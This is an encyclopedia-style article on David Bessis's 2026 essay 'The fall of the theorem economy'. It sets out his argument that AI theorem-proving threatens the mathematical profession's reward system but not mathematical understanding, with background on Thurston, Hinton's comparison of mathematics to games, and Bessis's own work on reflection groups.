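# David Bessis's essay "The fall of the theorem economy"

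## The essay, its author and its argument

*The fall of the theorem economy* is a long essay on artificial intelligence and the mathematical profession. The French mathematician David Bessis published it in his Substack newsletter in spring 2026, with the subtitle "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Bessis argues that mathematicians produce understanding but their profession rewards them for theorems, and that AI systems able to prove theorems will wreck this arrangement. The "theorem economy" is this arrangement, in which posts, prizes and standing go mainly to the people who prove hard theorems. Bessis calls the unwritten rule behind it the "honor code" of mathematicians and describes theorem-proving as their "official currency".

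### Bessis and his mathematics

Bessis earned a doctorate at Paris Diderot University in the late 1990s, spent about ten years on geometric group theory, and left research to found a machine-learning company in 2010, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Thinking Isn't What You Think It Is* (2024). Brain Bar's short biography, *David Bessis*, lists Yale and the CNRS, the French national research organisation, among the places where he worked.

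Bessis worked on reflection groups and their associated braid groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone. In a reflection group, every symmetry is a combination of mirror reflections. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form such a group, since each rotation amounts to two reflections in a row. The simplest braid groups describe the ways of winding strands around one another, and each reflection group has its own braid group. Bessis's best-known result is a proof of the 𝐾(𝜋,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, which act on spaces with complex-number coordinates. According to the conjecture, if all the mirrors are removed from such a space, the loops that can be drawn in what remains, and the ways of combining them, determine its shape up to continuous deformation.

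That theorem made his name, but in the essay he ranks it below a definition. The proof relied on a notion he had introduced in another paper, on what he called Garside categories, which he never submitted to a journal because he could not face writing out hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries. Once he had the right definitions, Bessis writes, the main theorem of that paper needed only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. The hard part had been sensing that some such theorem ought to exist and finding a language to state it in. That language later went into a 700-page book on the subject. He never wrote down the theorem he considers his best. He announced it in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk in Lausanne, when he had already left academia. He now thinks this was a mistake, because once he had claimed the result, nobody else had a reason to work out the proof.

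Bessis's book *Mathematica: A Secret World of Intuition and Curiosity* came out in French in 2022 and in English in 2024. In *Book review*, written for the magazine of the European Mathematical Society, Giansiracusa says the book is about what happens inside the mind of a mathematician at work, and notes that Bessis draws on introspection and personal history, not neuroscience. Bressoud, in *How to Learn Mathematics*, found it sometimes long-winded and repetitive but full of things worth thinking about. The book's thesis is that doing mathematics means going back and forth between intuition and logic until the two agree, and that this changes the person who does it. As a small example, Bessis told Quanta Magazine that people now see at once what a billion minus one is, whereas two thousand years ago, with Roman numerals, nobody could have answered easily. What feels like common sense is abstract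 mathematics that people have absorbed. In the book he calls the visible part of mathematics, the axioms and deductions, "official math", and the inner work that makes it usable "secret math". The essay applies that distinction to how mathematicians earn a living.

### The vocabulary of proof

A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. A proof is the reasoning that establishes the theorem, and a lemma is a smaller statement proved along the way. The proof of Euclid's theorem uses the lemma that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that, by the lemma, has a prime divisor. That divisor cannot be on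 the list, because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list contains every prime.

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. One example was the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. It was a conjecture from 1852 until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of a computer. The definition looks the least impressive of all these things, and in Bessis's half-joking version of the honor code, "definitions are worth zero points".

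The remaining terms concern proofs that computers check. Lean is a programming language for writing them. In Lean, Euclid's theorem is stated as "for every number n there is a prime p at least as large as n", and Lean rejects the proof if the writer skips why a prime divisor exists. People curate Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. It contains this version of Euclid's theorem, so anyone who needs a large prime in a later proof can use the result by name.

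Formalization means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check it, and autoformalization means having an AI system do the rewriting. In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues began formalizing Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, which settles how densely equal balls can fill eight-dimensional space. In February 2026 the company Math Inc. set its AI agent Gauss to work on Hariharan's unfinished project. Skuse recounts in *The Mathematician's Essay* that Gauss completed it in five days and then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks.

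### What prompted the essay

Bessis names one trigger for the essay, a speech in which Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, likened mathematics to chess and Go. Bessis was used to hearing such things from the general public. Hearing it from Hinton also cleared up something that had puzzled him for about a year, since a younger mathematician asked his advice on starting a business in AI for pure mathematics.

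Bessis could think of only a couple of useful products: a tool for searching the literature and an interactive assistant for writing proofs. He thought both would be hard to price and harder to sell. Yet startups in the field were rumoured to be raising hundreds of millions, and he had heard that Google was putting a huge effort into the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow whose million-dollar prize is small for such a company. The sums made sense to him only when he supposed that investors shared Hinton's picture of mathematics as a closed game with rules, which a company could promise to "solve" as DeepMind is supposed to have solved Go.

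The events of that winter made the matter pressing. On 5 February, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research questions meant to test what AI could do unaided, and AI systems solved more than half of them. Math Inc.'s sphere-packing formalization followed within weeks. On 3 March, Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon, posted an essay telling his colleagues that AI would soon prove theorems better than they do. Bessis's essay was online by 29 April, when a link to it appeared on the forum LessWrong. Reletter's *David Bessis*, a page in a newsletter directory, still listed it as the newest issue of his newsletter in late November.

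Bessis was one of many mathematicians writing essays about AI. Skuse, who describes a run of these essays, thinks the form suited the moment because a book would be out of date before it was published and a journal article leaves little room for opinion. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University had predicted in October 2025 that mathematicians would switch to formal methods once AI made these as quick as ordinary writing. Bessis complains that several such colleagues, including Avigad and Kontorovich, mention only in passing that there is more to mathematics than proving theorems. He wants it to be the main message. Akshay Venkatesh, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, had argued in December 2025 that mathematicians relieved of proving must put communication at the centre of their discipline, so the complaint would hardly apply to him.

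At that point AI was useful in research but had not settled any of the great problems. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes what came next. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes short programs and improves them by a kind of artificial evolution, slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 problems and matched it for 36. Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about whether a standard optimization method always reaches its target. The model kept producing wrong proofs, and Ryu fed the sound parts back to it. His colleague Terence Tao compared such systems to little jumping robots that could clear a six-foot wall but were nowhere near Mount Everest.

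According to Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by December 2026. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* reports that by then AI had also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and that mathematicians were still turning the proof's 17 million computer-checked lines into a readable argument.

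### The argument in six premises

Bessis writes discursively, with a good deal of autobiography, and does not number his steps. Put in order, they come to six.

1. The product of mathematics is understanding. Bessis takes this from William Thurston, the 1982 Fields medallist, who told an unsure student on an internet forum that what mathematics produces is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. Bessis gives the thought a physical reading. Understanding is a change in the brain of the person who does the mathematics, and the formal apparatus of axioms and proofs is worth having because it brings that change about.

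2. Understanding cannot be measured, so the profession rewards theorems. A committee can find out whether a candidate has proved a statement. It has no comparable test for whether the candidate has helped others to think more clearly. Bessis calls the true value of mathematics "ill-defined and intangible" and gives this as the reason the honor code exists. He does not regard the code as a plain error, since it limited nepotism and gave careers a fairly objective yardstick.

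3. This worked because people could rarely prove hard theorems without new concepts. Proving things is so difficult for the human mind, on this view, that the way to a major result led through slow work on new ideas until they became second nature. A hard theorem was therefore good evidence that its author had had an idea. Bessis likens the solution of a big conjecture to a "cryptographic proof" of conceptual innovation, in other words a token that others can check and that is very hard to fake.

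4. AI can prove theorems without them. A model trained on the whole mathematical literature can connect results that no single reader would have met together, and it can make far more attempts than a person. It need not stop on the way to introduce an object or a term that others could use. Bessis means this as a description of current systems. He expects machines to match people eventually at building concepts too, but thinks they may dominate problem-solving long before then, and his argument needs only that interval.

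5. If theorems stay the only currency, mathematicians lose standing and support. Bessis's word is "demonetized", and he thinks it could happen within a few years. He foresees students deserting the subject and money drying up. Part of the damage would come through public opinion: when a company announces that its AI has beaten mathematics, people will take it as a defeat for human thought, whether or not anyone has come to understand anything new. There is a loss inside the profession as well, because a mathematician who turns a machine's proof into something readable arrives after the prize has gone.

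6. What is valuable in mathematics survives. People will still want to understand the world, and copying out a finished answer does not give them that. Industrial robots are far stronger than humans, Bessis remarks, and humans still go to the gym. He predicts that doing mathematics without AI will become as unthinkable as doing it without LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians write their papers. He also hopes for a generation of young researchers who use AI to find their way around whole fields at a speed their elders cannot follow.

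The argument has two conclusions, the profession's loss and the survival of mathematics, and a reader could accept either and reject the other because they rest on different premises. The first requires that theorems were a stand-in for understanding, that AI has made them an unreliable one, and that the profession continues to reward them anyway. Because that last premise describes a choice, Bessis can spend the final part of the essay urging mathematicians to explain in public what their subject is for and to change what they reward. The second conclusion requires only that understanding is the product of mathematics and that people will continue to want it.

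Bessis's argument rests mostly on a claim about what mathematicians were producing all along, so it doesn't require AI to be bad at mathematics. He guessed that if the First Proof team set another ten questions of the same difficulty a year later, the leading laboratories would get all ten right. Each such gain worsens the threat to the profession, as long as the proofs arrive without the ideas that used to come with them. By contrast, much of the scepticism about AI in mathematics consists of predictions about what the machines will fail to do, which can go out of date in months.

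The subtitle sounds like a paradox because it uses "mathematics" in two senses. AI could destroy the profession, with its university posts, research grants, supply of students and the respect it enjoys. But it would barely touch the activity of making sense of numbers, shapes and structures, which goes on in people's heads and isn't changed by a proof that nobody has understood. Near the end of the essay, Bessis gives the second half of the subtitle another, sharper meaning. He writes that the AI laboratories, for all their noise about mathematics, are "barely engaging with mathematics itself", which he finds entirely normal because mathematics is not their business.

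## What mathematics produces: theorems or understanding

Both of Bessis's conclusions depend on the premise that the product of mathematics is understanding. If the product is theorems, then an AI system that proves them faster is a better mathematician, and it is hard to see what part of mathematics AI would "barely touch". Bessis defends the premise partly with a view of what mathematical objects are and partly with William Thurston's account of what mathematicians want.

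### Three accounts of the number 5

The sum 2 + 3 = 5 belongs both to official math, the system of axioms and deductions, and to secret math, the human work that makes the system usable. In one standard formal system, S means "the number after", so 2 is SS0 and 5 is SSSSS0. Its two rules for addition allow a + 0 to be replaced with a, and a + Sb with S(a + b). Applying the second rule three times and the first once turns SS0 + SSS0 into SSSSS0. A computer can do this without understanding that the symbols relate to counting. The secret part is whatever lets a person see that the answer is right, perhaps a mental picture of two fingers beside three.

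Formalists hold that mathematics is a game played with meaningless symbols. To them, 5 is a string such as SSSSS0, and "2 + 3 = 5" records that the rules lead from one string to another. Platonists hold that 5 is a real object outside space and time, which was prime before anyone could count. Bessis says, half-jokingly, that this has been a false choice for 2,300 years. His own view is conceptualism. He agrees with the formalists that the symbols mean nothing by themselves, but adds that people play the game only because they project meaning onto it. With practice, a person comes to feel that 5 is a thing. Platonists take that feeling as contact with something outside the mind, while Bessis thinks it comes from the way learning changes the brain.

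*Maths is built on concepts, all the way down* explains that Bessis treats mathematical objects like the general ideas in ordinary language, such as beauty or roundness. To say what a circle is, a formalist can point to the equation x² + y² = 1, and a Platonist to a perfect circle that every drawing imitates. Bessis would say that people who have handled wheels, compasses and equations form an idea of a circle precise enough to reason about, though none of them has ever seen a perfect one. He also mentions hunter-gatherer peoples who have no words for numbers above 5, as a sign that even small numbers have to be learned. A Platonist can answer that seven stones were seven before anyone had a word for the number, and Bessis's example doesn't settle that dispute.

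A remark attributed to David Hilbert illustrates the gap between formal content and human meaning. Venkatesh recalls it in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*: geometers should be able to replace "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, beer glass". Hilbert wanted proofs that did not rely on intuition, because intuition had led mathematicians into errors. The proofs would still be valid after the substitution, but Venkatesh says nobody would ever understand geometry in that form.

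He has a more striking example from the theory of groups. Textbooks define a group by a short list of properties. Using a program called OTTER, William McCune proved that a single equation does the same work:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Anyone who already knows the rules for groups can check that the left side simplifies to u. The program needed about thirty lines to derive the usual rules from this equation, and Venkatesh challenges his readers to work out how each of the first three lines leads to the next. He says he could never use the definition in a course. It is logically as good as the textbook definition, but it gives students no ideas they could use to think about groups.

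The premise does not strictly need conceptualism. A Platonist may want to see into the world of numbers, and a proof that no one can read would not help with that. A formalist can prefer one symbol game to another because people learn more from playing it. Bessis includes the philosophy because he expects readers to dismiss Thurston's words as "feel-good". It is harder to dismiss the argument that, if meaning exists only in minds, a proof that no mind has absorbed doesn't yet mean anything.

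### Thurston's case

Thurston's exchange with the unsure student took place on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. The student, muad, posted *What's a mathematician to do?* in October 2010, asking what a person without special talent could contribute to a subject made by people like Gauss and Euler. Thurston replied that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters because the struggle to prove it led people to new mathematics. In his view, what the theorem states, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, matters little. He added that understanding can also shrink, because experts die or change subject and leave behind mostly symbols, from which it is hard to recover their thoughts. So the stock of proved theorems could grow while fewer people understood them. The American Mathematical Society reproduced the answer on its blog in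 *On the purpose of doing mathematics* (2011).

Thurston had made the case at length in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), a response to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted the profession to recognise speculation and proof as separate roles. In the popular picture, which Thurston called the definition-theorem-proof model, mathematicians take some structures and axioms as given, ask questions about them, and look for a chain of deductions that settles each one. He objected that this leaves out where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn added speculation to the model but still measured progress in theorems. Thurston measured it by whether people come to think more clearly and effectively about mathematics. He compared counting theorems to having a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finding that a list of primes was not what one wanted.

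His main illustration of understanding is the derivative. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, which is the slope of the line touching the graph there. If x² is the distance a car has covered after x seconds, 6 is also the car's speed at the third second. The derivative also gives the best straight-line approximation near that point, 9 + 6(x − 3), and it is the slope a viewer would find by looking at the curve through an ever stronger microscope. Thurston remembered learning such pictures one at a time and working to reconcile each with the others. The differences between them begin to disappear when they are translated into exact definitions, so a list of theorems about derivatives would look the same whether the person who wrote it had one of these pictures or all of them.

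Thurston also compared two periods of his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He proved dramatic theorems quickly and published the most important in a dense, conventional style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising one another to stay out because he was "cleaning it out", although he thought plenty of good questions remained. When he later turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish everything he could prove. That field was thriving when he wrote the 1994 essay.

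The comparison is useful because Thurston did both, but it is a single case and he is the only witness. He said people left foliations because his papers were hard to learn from and because they saw little credit left to win. Only the first reason is about understanding. In a profession that rewarded explanation, students might have stayed to digest the results. The episode is decent evidence that strong theorems are not enough to keep a field alive, but weaker evidence about what is.

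Prominent mathematicians still hold Thurston's view. On a panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 (Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026), Venkatesh questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics and compared his own work to storytelling. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said that mathematicians had always valued understanding and had used various proxies for it. Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls theorems the "residue" of the work. Venkatesh, Vakil and Collas all made these remarks after AI had begun to solve open problems, which gave them a reason Thurston did not have in 1994 to value something other than theorems.

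### Hinton's closed system

Hinton compares mathematics with Go and chess because he sees it as a closed system with rules, which makes it particularly easy for AI. He repeated the argument at a conference in New York in late May 2026. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his point that a machine working in such a system can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by imitating expert moves and surpassed the experts once it generated its own training data. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has found a mistake to learn from without needing new data. He expects AI to pass the best mathematicians within a decade.

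Much of this is right, and Bessis accepts the forecast about proving theorems. A chemist has to run an experiment to test a prediction, but a model can use a program such as Lean to check a formal proof without consulting anything outside the computer. But Bessis objects to the comparison with games. Go and chess have winners and losers, and they belong to a class of games that Ernst Zermelo proved a theorem about in 1913.

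The theorem concerns games in which two players take turns, both can see the whole position, chance plays no part, and play must end after finitely many moves. In its modern form, it says that either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. The usual proof works backwards. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one or two matches left, the player to move wins at once. With three left, that player loses, because either choice leaves the opponent with one or two. With four or five left, the player to move can leave three and win. Continuing this way labels every pile as winning or losing for the player to move. The losing piles are the multiples of three, so from a pile of ten, the first player wins by taking one match and leaving nine.

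The same labelling would in principle solve chess, but chess has far too many positions. In a footnote, Bessis points out that AI has therefore not "solved" chess or Go, but only beaten people at them.

Mathematics as a whole has no final position and no rule for deciding a winner, so there is no outcome to label. The axioms and rules of inference determine which steps are legal, but not which statements are worth proving. Lean would accept an endless series of sums like 2 + 3 = 5 as readily as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Venkatesh quotes Edward Huntington, an American mathematician who studied axiom systems in the early twentieth century, making the same point about an elementary theorem of logic. Once someone asks the question, the postulates permit only one answer, but they don't require anyone to ask it.

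Hinton doesn't need mathematics as a whole to have a winner. A single conjecture resembles a game, or at least a puzzle, which a player wins by finding a proof. "Better than people" could then mean that AI proves more of the statements people pose than people do, and proves them faster. That claim is clear, and Bessis's reply doesn't refute it. His reply counters only the further inference that an AI better at such puzzles would have "solved mathematics".

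On the panel in Quanta Magazine, Alex Kontorovich described an experiment that could in principle test how much the rules determine. An AI system would start with the rules of logic and no library of human mathematics, as DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, and the test would be whether it ever proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He credited Peter Sarnak with popularising the question of such a "MathZero". The rules of chess determine which games went well, but a MathZero would need something other than the rules of logic to direct it towards whole numbers and their powers. If a system reached recognisable mathematics anyway, Hinton's comparison would look much better than Bessis allows. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does little to support Bessis. It shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some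 statements undecided. Mathematics is therefore not closed in the sense of answering every question, but that limits people working from those axioms as much as machines.

### The case for answers

Bessis acknowledges that some mathematicians think the whole point is to solve unsolved problems. Their good argument is that people easily imagine they understand something. Failing to prove a conjecture shows them that they don't, and a successful proof is evidence that they now do. In an interview that Bessis quotes, Terence Tao called the problem "kind of a proxy" for measuring progress. Problem-solvers can accept this and still insist on the proxy, because a subject in which nobody could fail would soon fill up with insights that nobody could check. Many of them also simply want to know the answer, as people who spent years on Fermat's equation wanted to know whether it had solutions.

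History supports both sides. Kontorovich told the panel that Fermat's Last Theorem has no consequences in itself, but that work on it forced mathematicians to study number systems in which factorisation into primes is not unique. His other example is Euclid's fifth postulate, the axiom about parallel lines. For two thousand years people asked whether it follows from the other four, and that work eventually led to Einstein's general relativity. Einstein needed the geometry of curved space, and knowing only that the postulate does not follow would have been of little use to him. That favours Thurston, but the people who opened up those subjects were mostly trying to get an answer, and they could not have known what else they would find.

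Thurston's printout of primes is not quite as useless as he made it sound, either. Gauss compiled long tables of primes, and Kontorovich suggests that without them he might never have noticed how the frequency of primes is related to the logarithm, one of the great insights of number theory. Kontorovich was concerned that people who leave the tables to a machine may stop noticing such patterns, which supports Bessis's view, but the tables were valuable before anyone could explain them.

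The strongest objection to the premise is that people can use results as black boxes, without understanding why they hold. Thurston conceded that people sometimes need a validated result only "so that they can quote it and rely on it". Other mathematicians began to use his own theorem about three-dimensional spaces this way very quickly, partly on the word of experts. Number theorists have published many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". In 1976 Gary Miller gave a fast test for whether a number is prime, whose guarantee depended on a generalized version of the hypothesis. A correct proof of that version would make the guarantee unconditional, even if nobody could follow the proof.

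In a smaller-scale example, Venkatesh describes setting up an elaborate conceptual apparatus in the appendix of one paper to decide whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the apparatus, but writes that he and his colleagues would not have bothered with it if a machine could have found the sign. So mathematicians build at least some concepts as a means of getting an answer, and would gladly skip them if they could. Bessis himself allows that unintelligible formal proofs may have "significant residual value".

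This qualifies the premise without overturning it. Theorems can be valuable, like steel, because of what others make from them. A chain of black boxes is still worth building if it ends in something that a person understands or something that works. Thurston's phrase "not theorems, by themselves" is compatible with that, since it doesn't imply that an unread theorem is worthless.

Bessis makes his largest concession for mathematics with practical applications. He would find it rational to spend 10 billion dollars on computing to solve the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power stations sooner, even if people took another century or two to understand the solution. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. He suggests seeing pure and applied mathematics as different compromises between intelligibility and applicability. An engineer who must keep a plasma inside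 a reactor can use a correct answer that nobody can explain.

Much of mathematics is on the engineer's side of that line. Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, cites a study that credits the mathematical sciences with £495 billion of value added in the United Kingdom in 2023 and 13 per cent of its jobs. He warns that such studies measure the activity mathematics makes possible and do not try to put a price on understanding. Together with the concession, the figures suggest that Bessis's premise is true of pure mathematics but only partly true of mathematics in general. That line also shifts over time, as it did for large primes, which had hardly any practical use until cryptographers began building codes on them in the 1970s.

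Applied mathematics can produce understanding too. Venkatesh describes the QR algorithm, a method for finding the eigenvalues of a matrix. A matrix is a table of numbers that can describe a stretching of space, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches along certain directions. The algorithm splits the matrix into two factors, multiplies them in the opposite order and repeats this until, in suitable cases, the eigenvalues appear along the diagonal. Venkatesh considers it remarkable pure mathematics, yet people looking for numerical answers discovered the concepts behind it, which pure mathematicians had missed. Few of the pure mathematicians he asked even knew of the algorithm. He blames their abstract way of setting up the subject, in which reversing the factors makes little sense.

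### Whether "understanding" is definite enough

Bessis regards understanding as a change in the brain and calls the benefit of pure mathematics the "neuroplastic elevation of our worldview". Neuroplasticity is the brain's capacity to change with experience. Understanding very likely does change the brain, but so does memorising a telephone number or being convinced by a false proof. A change in the brain therefore cannot by itself distinguish understanding from other kinds of learning. The word "elevation" is supposed to make that distinction, but it expresses a value judgement, which brain measurements cannot supply.

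Bessis's evidence consists largely of introspection, as Giansiracusa noted of his book. Mathematicians' reports of how they think are useful, but they are a poor test of understanding, since students often feel sure that they have followed a lecture and then cannot do the exercises. Thurston warned that understanding is "individual and internal" and hard to be fully aware of, even for the person who has it.

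Better evidence comes from what people can do. On the panel in Quanta Magazine, the physicist Janna Levin described students who get full marks on homework done with AI and then understand none of it in a timed test. Kontorovich said that test scores now form two clusters. Students who use AI to clear up their confusions do well, and those who have it write their answers fail. These are teachers' impressions without figures, but anyone can observe that a student can have all the right answers and be unable to produce the next one. In research, someone who understands a proof can find the gap in a faulty version, say what goes wrong if an assumption is dropped, and use the idea on another problem. A neuroscientist looking for the trace of understanding in the brain would first need tests like these to know whose brains to compare.

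Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and argued that people should not think of understanding as an inner process, because they show it by how they go on to act. A contributor to the online discussion *Wittgenstein and Thurston on Understanding* (2006) thought that only an extraordinarily generous reader could miss the difference between Wittgenstein and Thurston. Bessis would lose little by moving some way towards Wittgenstein, because his argument needs understanding to be real and distinct from the possession of theorems, and we can see that in the classroom without any theory of the brain.

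The notion of understanding remains vague. Venkatesh admits to leaving the word "concept" "embarrassingly vague", and Collas argues that understanding cannot be counted, since counting the people who have grasped an idea only counts how often someone has passed it on. A vague notion can still be useful. Nobody can define health exactly, but doctors know that a broken leg is worse than a bruise. Similarly, we can tell without a definition that a proof nobody has read has not yet shown anyone why its theorem is true. But the notion is too vague to settle closer comparisons, such as whether a fine textbook is worth more than a modest new theorem, and these are the comparisons hiring committees have to make.

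Because the standard is vague, readers may also suspect that mathematicians will change it whenever a machine comes close to meeting it. Bessis admits that it sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse" but cites earlier sources. Thurston wrote in 2011 that changes in how people think are a better measure of progress in mathematics than the truths they discover, and Bessis quoted the passage in his book before the current wave of AI. In 1628, Descartes accused the ancient Greeks of publishing their results while hiding the method that produced them. These sources show that Bessis didn't invent the standard in response to AI, but not that most mathematicians have ever worked by it.

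Collas stipulates that by understanding he means human understanding, and Kontorovich told the panel that he does not know what the word would mean for an AI. If the product of mathematics is a change in human minds, then people are needed to receive it, but not necessarily to bring it about. A machine that explained mathematics well would produce understanding in exactly the sense that Thurston meant.

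## Why a hard theorem was taken as proof of a new idea

Bessis's argument assumes that theorems were a reasonable stand-in for understanding. If hard theorems never had much to do with new ideas, there was no link for AI to break, and mathematicians have been rewarding the wrong thing for a long time.

### The honor code and Hardy's curse

Under the honor code, definitions earn no points and exposition, Bessis jokes, "counts negative". He finds the classic statement of this attitude in *A Mathematician's Apology*, a memoir by the English number theorist G. H. Hardy (1940). Hardy wrote that a mathematician's function is to prove new theorems, not to talk about what mathematicians have done, and that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds". He was past sixty and no longer had the energy for research, and he judged himself just as harshly, calling writing about mathematics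 a "confession of weakness".

"Hardy's curse" is Bessis's name for the hold this attitude has even over people who reject it. He says mathematicians complain in private about the obsession with who proved what first, and insist that teaching helps them understand their own subject, but they keep to the code in public, and only Fields medallists can say what they like. When readers on MathOverflow thanked Thurston for his answer to the unsure student, he replied that writing was much easier now that he no longer had any reason to fear how people would judge him.

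Hardy's remarks are better evidence of contempt for exposition than of contempt for definitions. He contrasted people who make things with people who explain them, and someone who invents a concept is making something. He also thought that painters felt the same way about art critics, so the scorn he described was not unique to mathematics. The claim that definitions are worth "zero points" matters more to the argument, and the main evidence for it is Bessis's own experience.

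Bessis credits the code with limiting favoritism. A professor who wants to place a favorite student can always praise the student's depth, which nobody can refute. It is much harder to pretend that the student has proved a theorem, or to dismiss an outsider who has. Hardy thought that no other subject had "such clear-cut or unanimously accepted standards", and that the mathematicians who are remembered almost always deserve to be. One exception he gave was John Farey, who he wrote was famous because he failed to understand a theorem that another man had proved perfectly fourteen years before.

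The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly argues in *Math after AI* (2026) that open problems are prestigious because solving one is the easiest way to show that work is both new and interesting. If people have been asking a question for years without finding an answer, an answer is both new and wanted. A new definition lacks this evidence because nobody was publicly waiting for it. Its value appears only when others use it, which may take decades. Peter Scholze, a German mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2018, has been working with Dustin Clausen on new definitions that have already simplified a good deal of existing mathematics. But the definitions are complicated and hard to learn, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Scholze himself is unsure how widely people will use them, so a committee scoring them today would have to guess.

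### Bessis's theorem and Bessis's definitions

Bessis's main example comes from his own career. He ranks two definitions from his preprint on Garside categories above the K(π,1) theorem that established his reputation. He circulated the preprint and the paper proving the theorem in October 2006, and readers can compare them to see how much the theorem relied on the definitions.

The conjecture is about the space that remains when all the mirrors are removed. For example, the reflection that turns every complex number x into −x leaves only 0 in place, so its mirror is a single point in the complex plane. Once that point is removed, a loop in the rest of the plane can go round it once, twice or not at all. Two loops can be stretched into each other exactly when they go round it the same number of times in the same direction.

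Topologists check whether the loops account for the whole shape by unrolling the space into a larger one, the universal cover. There, a trip round the hole leads to a new level instead of back to the start, as on the spiral ramp of a car park with infinitely many floors. If the larger space can shrink continuously to a point, as the ramp can, the loops account for the whole shape. The surface of a ball fails this test. Every loop on it shrinks to a point, so there is nothing to unroll, but the surface cannot shrink to a point within itself. According to the K(π,1) conjecture, the space without its mirrors passes the test for every finite complex reflection group, however many mirrors and dimensions there are. The π stands for the group of loops.

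In *Finite complex reflection arrangements are K(π, 1)*, Bessis traces the conjecture to Egbert Brieskorn, who stated it in 1971 for groups that come from real mirrors. Pierre Deligne soon proved that case, and other mathematicians proved most of the remaining ones, leaving only six exceptional groups, catalogued as G24, G27, G29, G31, G33 and G34.

For five of the six, the number of reflections needed to generate the group equals the dimension of the space. Here Bessis borrowed the overall plan of Deligne's proof, which relied on the way real mirrors cut a space into chambers. Complex mirrors don't cut the space, so Bessis had to invent substitutes, including certain straight paths he called tunnels. The argument for these five groups doesn't use Garside categories, and he had it two years earlier. His 2004 paper *Topology of complex reflection arrangements* named G31 as the only case left.

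G31 acts on a space of four dimensions but takes five reflections to generate, and the new tools did not apply to it directly. They did apply to a larger group, G37, and G31 consists of the elements of G37 that commute with one particular element of order 4. Bessis had an algebraic model of the space for G37, but the model had no symmetry matching that element. With such a symmetry, he could have used the part it leaves fixed as a model for G31.

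The definitions solved this problem. In 1969 F. A. Garside published a method for handling braids based on one special braid, a half-turn of the whole bundle of strands. Mathematicians can write any braid in a standard form, as a product of some number of half-turns and pieces of the half-turn, and so tell whether two complicated braids are the same. In a group of braids any move can follow any other, but in a category each move has a starting place and a finishing place, and it can follow only a move that finishes where it starts. Definition 2.4 of Bessis's *Garside categories, periodic loops and cyclic sets* lists conditions under which Garside's method still works in this wider setting. For example, any two moves from the same place must have a least common multiple, as whole numbers do.

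Definition 9.3 describes how to make a new Garside category out of an old one by cutting the special element into pieces. For example, two strands can only twist around each other, so each braid on them is a number of half-turns. If the special element is three half-turns, there are four ways to cut it into two successive pieces: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. These become the places of the "divided" category, while the original had only one place. The new category also has a symmetry that the original lacked, since swapping the pieces exchanges 1 + 2 with 2 + 1. The underlying braid group stays the same. For G37, cutting the special element in two gave Bessis the symmetry he was missing. The part that this symmetry fixes has 88 places, which he found with a computer, and it gave him his model for G31.

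Theorem 0.5, the preprint's main result and in Bessis's view his second best, uses the same construction. It is about braids that become a number of full turns when repeated enough times. A rotation of three strands by a third of a turn is one example, because three repetitions make a full turn. People had wondered whether every such braid could be the special element of some Garside structure. Bessis's answer was "Almost!" Every such braid can be, after a change of starting point, if one works in a divided category.

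The construction that Bessis calls a "magic ingredient" of his proof handled one of the six groups, which completed the proof of the conjecture. When he rewrote the argument in 2013, Bessis noted that the new version also covers the other five, making two sections of the older proof superfluous. But those five had already required new concepts of their own, such as the tunnels. His papers therefore support premise 3, that people could rarely prove hard theorems without new concepts, but they do not quite support the story of a theorem that depended on just two definitions.

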